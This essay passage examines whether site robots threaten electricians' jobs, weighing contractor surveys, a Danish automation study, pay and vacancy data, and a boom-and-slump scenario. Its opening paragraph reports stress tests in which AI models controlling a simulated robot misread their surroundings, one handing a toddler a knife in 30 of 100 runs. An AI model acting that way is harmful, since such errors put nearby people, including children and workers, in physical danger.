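The technology has advanced since February. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) report in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* that a general-purpose AI model has beaten the best specialised robot models at handling objects. But in their tests, several leading models often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. One brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so real robots wouldn't fail at this rate. Still,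 misreading a room is a serious fault in a machine that works near live circuits, which is a reason to expect electricians to keep supervising these robots.

### What contractors report

Robots seem to be spreading very quickly, according to a survey by BuiltWorlds, a construction technology network. The trade magazine Contractor (2026) reports that 79 percent of the general and specialty contractors surveyed used robots on building sites "in some capacity" in 2026, up from 29 percent in 2025. The share that had tested robots on at least one project rose from 12 to 32 percent.

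The magazine doesn't give the number of respondents, the size of their firms or the exact question. Chance is unlikely to explain the 50-point rise, since with 100 respondents a year the margin of error on each figure would be about 9 percentage points. The makeup of the sample is a bigger concern, because contractors interested in robots are more likely to fill in a survey about them, and different firms may have answered each year.

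The BuiltWorlds figure of 79 percent probably describes large contractors with an interest in technology. It can't be right for contractors in general, because about 92 percent of US construction firms have fewer than 20 employees. Even if every larger firm used robots, 77 percent of these small firms would also have to use them for the total to reach 79 percent. Under 1 percent of the smallest companies used robots in 2023, and adoption is very unlikely to have risen that much since.

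Using robots can also change very little for the trades. The most widely adopted supplier in the survey was Boston Dynamics, best known on building sites for a four-legged robot that takes photographs and scans. A contractor could use one every day without reducing electricians' work. Dusty Robotics, whose machine prints layouts on floors, had the most pilot projects. Three-quarters of respondents named better accuracy as a main benefit and 63 percent named less manual work, but neither answer shows whether they needed fewer people.

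A second survey, from the consulting firm Berkeley Research Group, did cover jobs, but it was about AI rather than robots (Loria, 2026, *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs*). Among North American respondents, 46 percent had changed the structure of their teams because of AI, 38 percent had retrained employees, 18 percent had added staff in certain areas, and 11 percent had cut staff.

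These are percentages of firms, not jobs, so total employment could have fallen even though more firms added staff than cut staff. Some of the hiring may have been for office jobs such as data analysis.

The results are also weak evidence about small contractors. More than two-thirds of the North American respondents had spent at least $250,000 on AI over two years, and 37 percent had spent $1 million or more. Even $250,000 over two years is $125,000 a year, roughly the median pay of two electricians. A typical specialty contractor has about nine people and would be unlikely to spend that much.

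### Whether robots fill jobs that nobody takes

Supporters of site robots often argue that the robots do work contractors can't find people to do. If every electrician has more work than they can handle, a robot that saves an hour of drilling lets them start the next job sooner, and nobody loses work.

The most detailed estimate for a single trade comes from Denmark. The Robot Report's *Denmark eyes automation to address electrician shortage* (2024) describes a study that the electricians' union and the employers' association jointly commissioned. Robot engineers from the consultancy HowToRobot watched electricians at work, analysed more than 50 of their tasks and judged 13 suitable for automation, including pulling cable, drilling, marking out and cutting channels in walls.

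The study starts from a projected shortfall of 6,700 electricians in 2030. It estimates that existing technology could cover 14 percent of this, equivalent to about 940 full-time electricians. New, fully automated systems could raise the figure to 70 percent, or about 4,700.

The first estimate is more believable because contractors can already buy the tools, many of which are simple aids such as drills that cut square holes, whereas the second depends on machines that nobody has built. Cable pulling was one of the most promising tasks, yet robots still handle flexible cable badly. HowToRobot also earns its money by advising companies on automation, and the article in The Robot Report came from HowToRobot itself.

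Even if both estimates are right, the hours saved don't depend on a shortage. If Denmark had enough electricians in 2030, the existing tools would still do the work of about 940 of them, and customers would have to order more electrical work to keep everyone employed. The employers' association said the study "debunks the myth" that robots take people's jobs, but that conclusion depends on the projected shortfall occurring.

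### Checking shortage claims against pay and vacancies

A shortage exists at a particular rate of pay. Contractors who can't hire enough electricians can offer more money, which draws people into the trade and leads some customers to postpone work. Rising pay and hard-to-fill vacancies together are therefore better evidence of a shortage than a projection.

Danish vacancies pointed to a shortage of electricians in 2024. The Robot Report cites official figures showing that just over a third of advertised electrician jobs went unfilled. A lack of labour was holding back 37 percent of electrical contractors, compared with 24 percent of firms in industry generally. The article gives no wage figures, so readers can't tell whether contractors had tried paying more.

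Rivière and Denain put the shortage of skilled construction workers in the United States at hundreds of thousands. Pay data give less support to this, at least for electricians. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, electricians' median pay rose 2.6 percent between May 2023 and May 2025, from $61,590 to $63,190, while the median for all occupations rose 6.1 percent, from $48,060 to $50,980. If contractors across the country had been competing fiercely for electricians, electricians' pay should have risen faster than other workers'.

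This test isn't conclusive. Apprentices count as electricians in these figures, so hiring many of them would lower the median even if everyone got a raise. The figures also leave out overtime, and the Bureau doesn't design its survey to track changes from year to year. Contractors near large data centre projects may be paying much more than the national figure. But the figures don't look like those of a trade in severe shortage everywhere.

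Vacancy counts can also overstate a shortage, because some jobs are always open. If a trade of 1,000 people has 200 job changes a year and each job takes six and a half weeks to fill, about 25 jobs will be vacant at any time, even though every employer eventually finds someone.

A robot can also hold down electricians' pay during a genuine shortage. Contractors who might otherwise have had to raise pay to attract staff can use the robot to finish more work at the old rate. Nobody loses a job, but electricians may miss a raise. They may still prefer that to years of drilling above their heads. The Danish study found that better working conditions were the most important benefit overall, and a contractor who took part noted that some people now entering the trade will work until they are over 72.

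### When a building boom ends

Suppose a region has 100 electricians and enough orders to employ 120. Robots then cut the electrician's time on each job by 10 percent, but this brings in no new orders. Later, orders fall by a quarter.

| | Without robots | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| Electricians needed in the boom | 120 | 108 |
| Electricians employed in the boom | 100 | 100 |
| Electricians needed after the boom | 90 | 81 |
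| Electricians out of work after the boom | 10 | 19 |

During the boom, the robots appear to have no effect on employment, because the only change is a shorter waiting list. After the boom, nearly twice as many electricians are out of work as would have been without the robots. A survey or trial conducted during the boom would miss this later unemployment. The interviews with owners of Ohio metalworking firms have the same weakness.

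The number of electricians who lose work in a slump may depend on whether contractors own or rent their robots. A contractor who rents can return the robot and keep the electricians, especially if pay falls and makes hand drilling cheaper. In the earlier example, buying a robot made sense only with at least 750 hours of use a year. But an owner has already paid for the machine and needs just 125 hours to cover the $5,000 a year for maintenance. Owners could therefore keep using their robots long after there was too little drilling to justify buying one.

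Apprentices face a similar timing problem. Someone who starts training at the height of a boom qualifies four or five years later, possibly during a slump, when contractors already have the robots they bought while short of staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects much of the growth in US electricians' jobs to come from data centres and the power grid, so a long pause in that construction would severely test the shortage argument.
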